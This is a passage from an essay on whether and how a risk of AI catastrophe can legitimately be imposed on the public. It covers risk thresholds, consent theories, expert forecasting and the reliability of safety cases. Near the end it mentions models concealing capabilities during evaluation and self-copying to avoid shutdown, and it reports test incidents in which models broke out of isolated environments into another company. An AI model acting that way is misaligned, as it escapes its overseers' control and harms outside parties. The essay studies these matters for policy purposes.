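| Outsider | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | −9.01 |

The developer accepts and the outsider refuses, although neither has misread the evidence. They disagree because the company can lose no more than it owns, while the outsider could die and gains only a slightly better product. More testing would resolve their disagreement only if it moved the estimate above 9.1% or below 0.1%.

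A regulator might decide by adding up everyone's gains and losses. With one developer and one outsider, the joint limit is 11/1,111, or 0.99%, so the regulator would narrowly reject the release. With one developer and 1,000 such outsiders, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The result depends heavily on whose gains and losses are counted, and on whether one person's profit can make up for another's death. A developer that considers only its own stakes decides both questions in its own favour.

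Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% must still accept that 1% is the right figure. Jeffrey could respond that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. But reviewers also make choices before they have any probability to report, and Heather Douglas focused on these in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and reported different numbers of tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours may make the chemical look more dangerous than it is, while counting them as healthy may leave people exposed to a poison. Someone who later reads only the cancer rate cannot tell how the doubtful slides were counted.

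AI testers face the same problem. Suppose they try 2,000 attacks on a model. One attack produces instructions that would clearly help to make a weapon, and nine produce partial instructions that might. The success rate is 0.05% if the testers ignore the partial instructions and 0.5% if they count them. Suppose, for simplicity, that this rate equals the probability of disaster. The developer, whose limit is 9.1%, accepts either way. The outsider, whose limit is 0.1%, accepts only at the lower rate. The testers' decision about whether to count the nine partial instructions therefore determines whether the release meets her limit, even if they have never thought about what she could lose.

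In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. For example, because a disaster would be terrible, a reviewer may demand stronger proof that a filter works, but she may not declare that it works just because she wants patients to get new medicines sooner.

If Douglas is right, the public can still set the limit, but it also has to give reviewers some guidance on how to handle doubt. The Executive, for example, described a rule that engineers should generally use cautious figures when they assess a plant. A regulator could require AI testers to count ambiguous answers as failures, and could put that rule out for public comment along with the risk limit. No set of rules will cover every doubtful result. When the rules don't cover a result, reviewers can calculate the probability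 with the result counted each way and publish both figures. The choice affects the decision only if the figures fall on opposite sides of the limit, and in that case reviewers can refer it to the body that set the limit.

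## Accepting a risk for people who had no part in the decision

A country could let its voters choose a risk threshold, have competent reviewers check every safety case against it, and still impose the risk on billions of people who had no vote. An engineered virus would spread across borders and infect people who have never used an AI system. The voters can accept the risk for themselves, but the country needs another justification for exposing everyone else to it.

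A rule that protected people from every risk they hadn't agreed to would forbid driving. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, in a 2012 survey listed on PhilArchive, call this the "problem of paralysis". In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how low a probability of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights.

Nozick saw no principled way to choose a probability below which imposing a risk is permissible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk. His tradition holds that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, and if there is no minimum size of harm, it is unclear why there should be a minimum probability. A limit of one in ten million would also allow a man to aim a gun with ten million chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pull the trigger for fun. The reason for imposing a risk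 matters as well as its size, so a safety case needs to do more than show that a risk is tiny to establish that anyone may impose it.

Adding up the harm doesn't solve the problem either. The same entry compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so minimising expected deaths would mean exposing the one person to the 90% risk.

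### Real and imagined consent

Users can consent to a risk to themselves if the developer tells them about it. As Lazar says, they cannot consent for anyone else. Requiring everyone else's consent would give eight billion people a veto. According to the encyclopedia entry, a society run this way would end in stalemate, because any resident could stop anyone from driving through town. That objection is weaker against a veto on one unusually dangerous model, because ordinary life would go on without the model. But someone would refuse almost any release, and young children can't give informed consent.

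Philosophers have asked what rules people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Harsanyi assumed that such a person would think she had an equal chance of being anyone, and would choose the rules with the best expected result. John Rawls assumed that she wouldn't know the probabilities, and argued that she would choose the rules that made the worst position as good as possible.

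In the earlier example, a model would save 1,000 lives a year through medical research but might cause an event that kills 100 million people. If the yearly probability of that event is one in ten million, Harsanyi's chooser accepts the model, because she compares 1,000 lives saved with ten expected deaths. Rawls's rule barely helps his chooser decide, because someone dies young whichever option she picks. If the model offered only convenience, she would reject it however small the risk. Rawls meant his rule for a society's basic institutions, not for single products, but a company that appeals to hypothetical consent still has to say whose version it is using and why.

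Even if everyone accepted Harsanyi's version, real people would still know a good deal about their own positions. A farmer who cannot afford the new medicines knows she will not be among the 1,000. What she would have chosen without that knowledge may show that the release is reasonable, but it doesn't mean she agreed to it.

### Paying the victims

A developer could instead promise to compensate anyone its model harms. The philosopher Richard Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Debris from a plane falls on him and he loses an arm. Ten million people live under the flight path, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten injuries are likely. Banning air travel to prevent them seems excessive, but leaving Jeb with nothing seems wrong. Endörfer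 supports something like the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that a risk is allowed only if victims are guaranteed compensation that reasonably reduces their harm.

Compensation would work for many harms from AI. A regulator could require a developer to insure its customers and strangers against fraud that its model makes easier. It does not work for a catastrophe, because nobody can compensate the dead. Their families could receive money, but at $10 million per death, paying for 100 million deaths would cost a thousand trillion dollars, about eight times what the world produces in a year.

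*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm beyond what could realistically be repaired. This rule would stop a company from risking losses it could never repair. But if applied regardless of probability, it could bring back paralysis by forbidding even ordinary driving, since a driver with enough bad luck might cause a fire that destroys a town. Compensation is better treated as an additional requirement for releases that can be justified on other grounds.

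### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, looks for those grounds in what people could reasonably reject. It compares one person's complaint with another's and does not add complaints together, so no number of people with headaches could outweigh one person's death. Johann Frick extended the theory to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

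- The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.
- The third fully protects 999,000 children and fails 1,000 others, whose names are already known.

Consider one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to her and the second is worth

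$$0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 0 = 9.99.$$

Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second vaccine, and the same is true of every other child. Frick concludes that this vaccine is justifiable to each of them, including those who later die, because it was the best choice for each child at the time. Nobody could justify the third vaccine to the 1,000 named children in this way. Frick's view is called ex ante contractualism because it is based on the complaints people have before the outcome. The ex post version is based on their complaints in the expected outcome, in which some children have died, and it supports the first vaccine.

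Frick's argument could justify some AI releases. Suppose that a release lowers a person's yearly risk of death from disease by one in a million and adds a one-in-ten-million risk of death in a catastrophe. Her overall risk falls by nine in ten million, so the developer can truthfully tell her that she benefits. The farmer who can't get the medicines receives only the added risk. Ex ante contractualism still permits the release, because a patient would lose nine times as much if it were refused as the farmer loses if it is accepted. The developer could explain this to the farmer, but it could not claim to have done what was best for her.

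Rüger thinks ex ante contractualism gives ignorance too much weight. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of stronger glass. The villain will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive but be disfigured, which counts as 9.5 on the same scale. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism protects her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected result is about 9.62 if the villain shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots the others, so ex ante contractualism lets the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change whom the view protects.

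Suppose a model's safeguards against fraud fail mainly in one language, so its speakers would suffer nearly all the losses. If the developer knows this, those speakers have a strong complaint. If it never tests the safeguards in different languages, the same losses look like a small risk to everybody. Frick partly answers this by appealing to justifiable limits on the effort required to find out who would suffer, and testing in another language takes little effort. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and discounts each person's complaint by the objective risk to them, whatever the decider knows. A reviewer who adopted either idea would have to check whether the developer had looked for groups at special risk.

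Contractualism has more trouble with catastrophes. Jeb has a strong complaint on the ex post version because somebody under the flight path was almost certain to be hurt. An AI catastrophe with a yearly probability of one in ten million will probably hurt nobody, and Endörfer suggests that even the ex post version might then give complaints less weight because the harm is unlikely. If the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, each person's yearly risk is one in ten million, about the same as the risk from lightning. No individual can complain of a larger risk than that, even though the expected toll is 800 deaths a year and humanity could end.

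The legal scholar Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), doubts that contractualists can regulate risk without making the trade-offs between people that they wanted to avoid, and this case supports her. Jussi Suikkanen proposes a middle position that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. That would give more weight to Jeb's injury, but it is less clear how it would help with a disaster that will probably never happen. A safety case needs a limit on the size of a possible disaster as well as a justification to each person.

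### A system that works to each person's advantage

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, accepts that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but thinks other considerations can override it. On his criterion, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, neighbours who are allowed to drive endanger each other, but both are better off than if neither could drive. Modern life includes many such exchanges, often of one kind of risk for a different kind of benefit.

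The farmer imposes no comparable danger on an AI company. The company might answer that she belongs to a wider system, in which she puts up with risks from power stations and aircraft and gets electricity and faster emergency aid in return. But if that system includes all modern technology, she already gains so much from it that she could still be better off overall after one more reckless release. To constrain a developer, the criterion must require that she be better off with this release, or with a policy of allowing releases like it, than without.

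On this reading, the developer could help meet the criterion by making the medicines affordable where she lives, paying for disease monitoring there, and testing its safeguards in her language. If this lowered her risk of death from disease by more than the release added to her risk of death, she would gain from the exchange. Her gain might still be tiny compared with the company's profit, so the system could work to her advantage without being equitable. People disagree about what would make it equitable, and they may reasonably want a say in the answer.

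### Who counts as affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that, taken strictly, the principle gives practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything. This is because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. If a regulator accepts a safety case, the model may endanger everyone, but if it rejects the case, the model endangers nobody abroad. Since the regulator must know who should take part before it decides, it would have to include anyone whom any possible decision might affect. The choice of which options to consider also affects people, so the regulator would also have to include anyone who could be affected by an option it might have considered.

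Giving a say to everyone a decision might affect looks absurd in most cases, since few people think that Bolivians should vote on parking in Stockholm. But a model that could help someone start a pandemic puts almost everyone at risk. A regulator could include only people whose risk exceeds some minimum, but it would then have to choose the minimum, which is Nozick's problem again. A rival principle gives a say only to people whom a decision binds. That would include far fewer people, but it would exclude anyone whom a release endangers but does not bind.

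Foreigners are the largest group of adults with no vote. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) points out that AI development is concentrated in a few companies in the United States, China and Europe, but its long-term effects will be global. International organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, slightly more than national authorities did, but none had become the central regulator.

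A domestic election can include people who don't use AI, but it may not protect them if most voters are users who gain from a release. Frick and Hansson's questions about who gains and who only bears the risk are more useful here than counting votes.

Adults have to decide for young children. Parents may accept a risky operation for a child because the child needs it, and the vaccine example relies on the same reasoning. A parent who welcomes an AI model because it makes her own job easier cannot justify the risk to her child this way. The child will also be exposed to the risk for longer. At a constant yearly risk, someone with 80 years ahead of her bears about twice the lifetime risk of someone with 40.

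Future people cannot vote, consent or appeal, and many of them will exist only because of decisions made now, since even small changes in people's lives alter who meets whom and which children they have. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) contend that this makes Nozick's difficulty much worse. Many everyday actions have large and unforeseeable long-term effects, so a strict rule against doing harm would require people to do as little as possible. They think the most promising response is a demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term. Their argument would not excuse a developer from considering future people, because extinction is a foreseeable kind of harm, unlike the distant effects of driving to work. A trustee could argue against a release on behalf of future generations, but those generations could not dismiss a trustee who argued badly.

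### When the world cannot vote

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Buchanan and Keohane set a standard for global institutions that doesn't depend on a global vote. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because many governments do not represent their people, and they think global democracy is not feasible for now. Under their standard, democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. The institution must not persistently violate the most basic human rights, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and must broadly follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. It must also give outsiders enough reliable information to judge whether it meets these requirements and to contest its aims.

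An international body that reviewed safety cases could meet this standard if democracies could leave it and outside researchers could inspect its reasons. A national regulator would have more difficulty, since other democracies have not agreed to let it decide how much danger their citizens face. It could come closer by inviting reviewers from those democracies and giving them a right to object before a release. A company that accepts its own safety case would not meet the consent requirement even if it published everything.

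The standard is a reasonable second best for foreigners who live in democracies. People under a dictatorship get less from it because no government represents them, though they may benefit from human rights protections and outside critics. The standard also compares an institution only with feasible alternatives, so a poor institution could count as legitimate until somebody builds a better one. For a risk of extinction, the standard would also have to require that an institution can refuse a release even when its members want the benefits.

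### How physicists accepted a risk to the Earth

Physicists faced this problem when testing the atomic bomb. According to a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that when Kent asked the physicist Hans Bethe about the figure, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that the true risk was far smaller. Even so, Compton had apparently chosen a limit for the whole world, and Kent found no sign that readers of the interview objected.

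Kent was mainly concerned with RHIC, a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that its collisions could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of strange matter that would convert everything around it until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists who examined the danger reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. From this they calculated upper limits on the probability of disaster over the collider's planned ten years.

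One group, led by Arnon Dar, put its main limit on the risk at two in a hundred million and called it safe. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population of about six billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. The other group, led by Wit Busza, gave one in 100,000 as its most cautious limit after revision, or up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the limit would have to be about $10^{-15}$ per year, even if future generations' lives counted for nothing. Dar's limit, spread over ten years, was two million times higher.

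Dar's group also claimed that its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. At the limit it had calculated, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be

$$1 - (1 - 2 \times 10^{-8})^{50{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Busza's group had made a similar mistake. The first version of its paper said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". These physicists were capable, but their errors concerned what their numbers meant for the public. Kent objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had set the criteria for going ahead, without representatives of the public or specialists in risk.

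Busza's group revised its paper in response. The new version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explicitly leaves open what level of risk is acceptable and relies mainly on a different argument, that well-established laws of physics firmly exclude the disaster. Kent allowed that this might be defensible. He also stressed that the limits were not estimates of the risk, since failing to rule out a risk is no evidence that it exists. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) agrees that the flaws don't imply a high probability of disaster. But Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, notes that colliders tend to explore areas where theory is uncertain, which is a reason for caution about relying on theory alone.

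In their reply, the physicists, like Jeffrey's ideal scientists, now reported probabilities and left others to decide what was tolerable, but nobody else took up that question. Kent understood that the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original paper, and knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again after the revision. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) adds that the paper was supposed to reassure the public, and argues that the paper's mistakes are a reason to take seriously the possibility of undiscovered errors in a later safety study of another collider.

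Kent proposed that people agree on acceptable limits on risk in advance, and that experts with no stake in an experiment help examine its risks well before it begins. Both proposals suit frontier AI, where the need is greater because developers have no safety record for a new model comparable to the billions of years of natural collisions the physicists could cite.

### Fairness inside the safety case

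One way to get the question answered is to require the developer to address it in the safety case. Zoe Porter, Habli and co-authors developed a method for this, called an ethics assurance argument, which Habli and colleagues summarise. It has the same structure as a technical safety argument, but its main claim is that benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably across everyone affected.

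The developer first has to argue that the system brings benefits, causes no unjustified harm and does not unduly restrict anyone's control over their own life. It then has to justify the trade-offs between these. Two of the supporting claims are especially relevant to people outside the decision. One is that no group bears risk without benefit, and the other is that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The first comes close to Hansson's criterion, and a safety case for the model in the farmer's example would not meet it until the farmer received some benefit.

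This would improve on a safety case that reports only a total probability. A reviewer could ask for a table of who gains and who is at risk, and reject a case that left out non-users or people abroad. But the developer would still choose the groups, describe their interests and estimate their benefits. A company could justify the risk to a reviewer by writing that farmers will gain from cheaper medicine, without asking any farmer whether she could reach a clinic.

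To justify the release to the farmer, someone has to give her reasons she can understand and a chance to respond that could change the decision. Porter and colleagues allow for this, because they want affected people "or their representatives" to understand and accept the trade-offs. But Habli and colleagues give regulators as an example of such representatives. If the regulator answers to a government that the farmer cannot vote for, its agreement does little to justify the release to her. The argument would be more convincing if people at risk chose their own representatives, and if the developer had to include their objections in the safety case as evidence against its claims. A reviewer could then reject the case because the developer had not answered those objections.

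Children and future people cannot take part in the decision, so a developer can explain its reasons only to someone who represents them. That representative should have no stake in the release and should be able to force a reconsideration.

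## How reliable expert judgment of AI safety is

Deferring to AI safety experts makes sense only if they judge better than the people who defer to them. An outsider can most easily check whether the experts agree. If two groups of specialists give estimates of the same risk that differ by a factor of 100, at least one group is far from what the evidence supports, and a minister has to work out which.

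### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants went through four stages of deliberation, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were "superforecasters", people who had predicted events up to about two years ahead with unusual accuracy. The Institute offered bonuses to participants who argued persuasively and guessed one another's forecasts correctly, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

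IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives nearly 3% as a forecasting tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the median for specialists in the field. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs because no one could soon embarrass them by checking a forecast for 2100. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run.

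The specialists were not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the Institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about extinction. The readers also pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but said the organisers had not thought much about this kind of framing.

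*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The initial median was 25% among the eleven worried participants, all specialists, and 0.10% among the eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates credited growing public and political attention to AI risk, rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

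Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, and different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. One of the best questions they found that would be settled by 2030 was whether evaluators would discover that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups differed more over how quickly the world can change and how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

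This is awkward for the epistemic view, because more testing would not soon show which group to believe. But the disagreement matters less for some decisions than it seems to. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 is roughly one in 64,000 a year, about 150 times the illustrative limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues gave for a much smaller disaster. The sceptics were estimating the risk from all AI, but even if that risk were divided equally among a hundred systems, each would exceed the limit. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. Experts who disagree this much could still agree to reject a safety case, but they would find it harder to agree that particular safeguards had brought the risk low enough to accept one.

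### Which catastrophe, and by when

More recent surveys have not produced a single expert estimate. The Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe that is directly caused by AI and kills more than a tenth of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' answers and contrasts them with the 25% chance of extinction within a few decades that it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

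In another study, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds (Noetel 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery 2026) reports much higher probabilities from the same study, for a much broader class of disasters.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
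| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| Experts in the study Noetel describes | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, within five years | Over 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |

The last two rows are compatible, since a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, while a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. But a minister who heard only that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% could draw the opposite conclusion about expert opinion from one who heard only that they put it at 0.3%. Experts can also disagree widely when they all answer the same question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance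 of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

A survey also measures something different from a review. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the panel's first three rounds. Reviewers who spent two months examining one model could know much more about it than the survey figures suggest, though the eight-week project in 2023 gives little reason to expect that the extra time would make them agree.

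### Good forecasts of the wrong thing

Goldman advised novices facing experts who disagree to ask who has been right before. The Institute could try this once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. It reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that existing trends would continue.

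Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The specialists' better forecast gives a minister little reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk more, because across all the resolved questions, accuracy had no significant correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk.

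Forecasts made since then have often been too low as well. In late 2025, the median expert on the Institute's panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A system reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. That conclusion was about benchmarks, and this benchmark was small. A reader observed that the 33% score came from solving five problems.

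*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

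Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Specialists underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The most accurate forecasters were therefore people who profit from releases. But these forecasts were about what AI can do, and a company can predict that very well without being good at judging whether its safeguards will hold.

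Underestimating progress can still undermine a safety case. An argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe has to leave a margin for later improvement, and a reviewer who expects too little improvement will accept too small a margin. If specialists have tended to underestimate progress, reviewers should ask for a wider margin than their own forecasts suggest.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

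The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in 2026, they argue that these estimates do not come from any validated method. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating a guess as a measurement because it is stated as a percentage. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Institute's panel.

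They also think that a government has to justify its use of power, and should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This resembles Estlund's test for experts who want to rule. The principle counts against a costly ban that rests only on somebody's estimate that the risk of catastrophe is 10%. But the same objection applies to a company or regulator that exposes the public to danger because somebody has estimated the risk at one in ten million. If nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, nobody can show that it is below a limit. Since the developer has the burden of proof, the lack of a sound method is a reason to reject any safety case that depends on such an estimate.

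Experts might estimate risk more reliably if they borrowed a method from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 1975 American study of reactor safety broke a rare disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. This works when engineers can list the ways in which a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues think nobody can do the same for frontier AI, because people use it for almost anything. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires developers to use the best available method, but Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which method that is. A reviewer can still break a safety case into smaller claims and estimate the probability of each, but the combined estimate will leave out any failure that nobody thought to list.

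### What reviewers have missed before

Reviewers might do better than forecasters, because they examine a particular system and a written argument. Older industries have reviewed safety cases for decades but have little evidence of how well this works, as Habli and colleagues acknowledge. David Rinehart and co-authors looked for evidence by surveying more than fifty sources and interviewing nearly a dozen practitioners. Their report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), sets out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of safety cases and similar arguments. Engineers can explain in interviews why they value safety cases, for instance because writing down an argument exposes its assumptions, but interviews cannot establish how many accidents the method has prevented.

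A better test would compare similar plants with and without safety cases, but regulators usually require them across a whole industry, often after a disaster. Regulators also tend to change training, inspection and management at the same time. If accidents then become rarer, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows how a review can go wrong even when the right organisations take part. The maritime patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades.

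BAE Systems had already prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, and a Ministry of Defence team had accepted it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had identified "open" and about 30% "unclassified", while giving its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading the reports. He traced much of this to a shared assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. By the clean-record calculation, thirty years without such a fire would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 10% for the fleet.

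The people who wrote and approved this safety case knew far more about aircraft than the public did. They failed because they treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. A defender of the epistemic view can fairly say that this was not competent judgment, so the acceptance was never legitimate. From outside, though, the process appeared to meet that view's standard, because the manufacturer's engineers had written the case, an independent company had endorsed it, and the responsible officials had signed it.

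### Safe because nobody found a fault

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that proposals for frontier AI have a similar weakness, in that most treat a system as safe to release because the developer has looked for problems and found none. In aerospace, by contrast, a plane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case for AI should likewise begin before training, record how each decision reduced a danger, and continue until the developer retires the system. It might cover, for example, what the developer removed from the training data or why it chose a design whose reasoning is harder to inspect.

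Feakins and colleagues also criticise the reasoning in some of the arguments. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly with evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Reviewers most need to examine that explanation. If an expert failed to carry out an attack in a week, the developer still has to explain how that result supports a claim about every attacker for a year.

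The researchers who brought safety cases to frontier AI justified them partly by their use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI developers leave out the methods those industries use. This is a good point, but the Nimrod team worked in one of those industries, and the evidence from them is so thin that AI developers could copy their methods faithfully and still not know how much safety they had gained.

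Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would rather have developers collect evidence than write safety cases, because he thinks writing them is bad for researchers' thinking. Someone whose task is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development. How hard people look for that evidence probably depends less on whether it goes into a safety case than on what happens to employees who find a reason to delay a launch.

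*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a harsher criticism. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, but speak only for themselves. They reviewed the safety policies of five leading developers, dated December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or how it would estimate the total. The policies also treated test results as if they showed everything a model could do. A test can show that a model has an ability, but one that fails may still succeed with better prompting, or may have concealed what it can do.

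Collman and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding words to the companies' sentences. Google DeepMind, for instance, described how it would handle models that "pose" risks of severe harm. They change this to models that "we assess to" pose such risks, because the policy does nothing about a dangerous model that the company has judged harmless. They want developers to estimate their own chance of having overlooked a danger, even if the estimate is a guess.

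Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably distrust that guess, but the two positions are closer than they seem. A developer that published a 5% chance of having missed something important would be admitting uncertainty without claiming to have measured it, and a reviewer could ask why the figure was not 20%. Collman and colleagues are less careful about their own confidence. They write that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI at the present level of understanding, and that no formal risk assessment should be needed to see this, although a company would not be allowed to claim safety on the same basis.

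### When the assurances failed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into another company without the researchers' knowledge, and other developers then disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg report (2026).

The researchers had relied on the test environments being isolated. That is easier to check than most claims in a safety case because it concerns ordinary computer security, not the inner workings of a model. If experts at leading companies can be wrong about it, outsiders have reason to be less confident in claims that are harder to check, such as that a model would never deceive its operators.

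Defenders of the experts can reply that experts also found the errors and published them. OpenAI investigated its own tests, and METR, an independent research group, added details of what had gone wrong. An essay in the *Breakthrough Journal*, whose two writers disclaim any special knowledge of AI, compares such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits to find out where it fails. It adds that OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a released model would behave this way.

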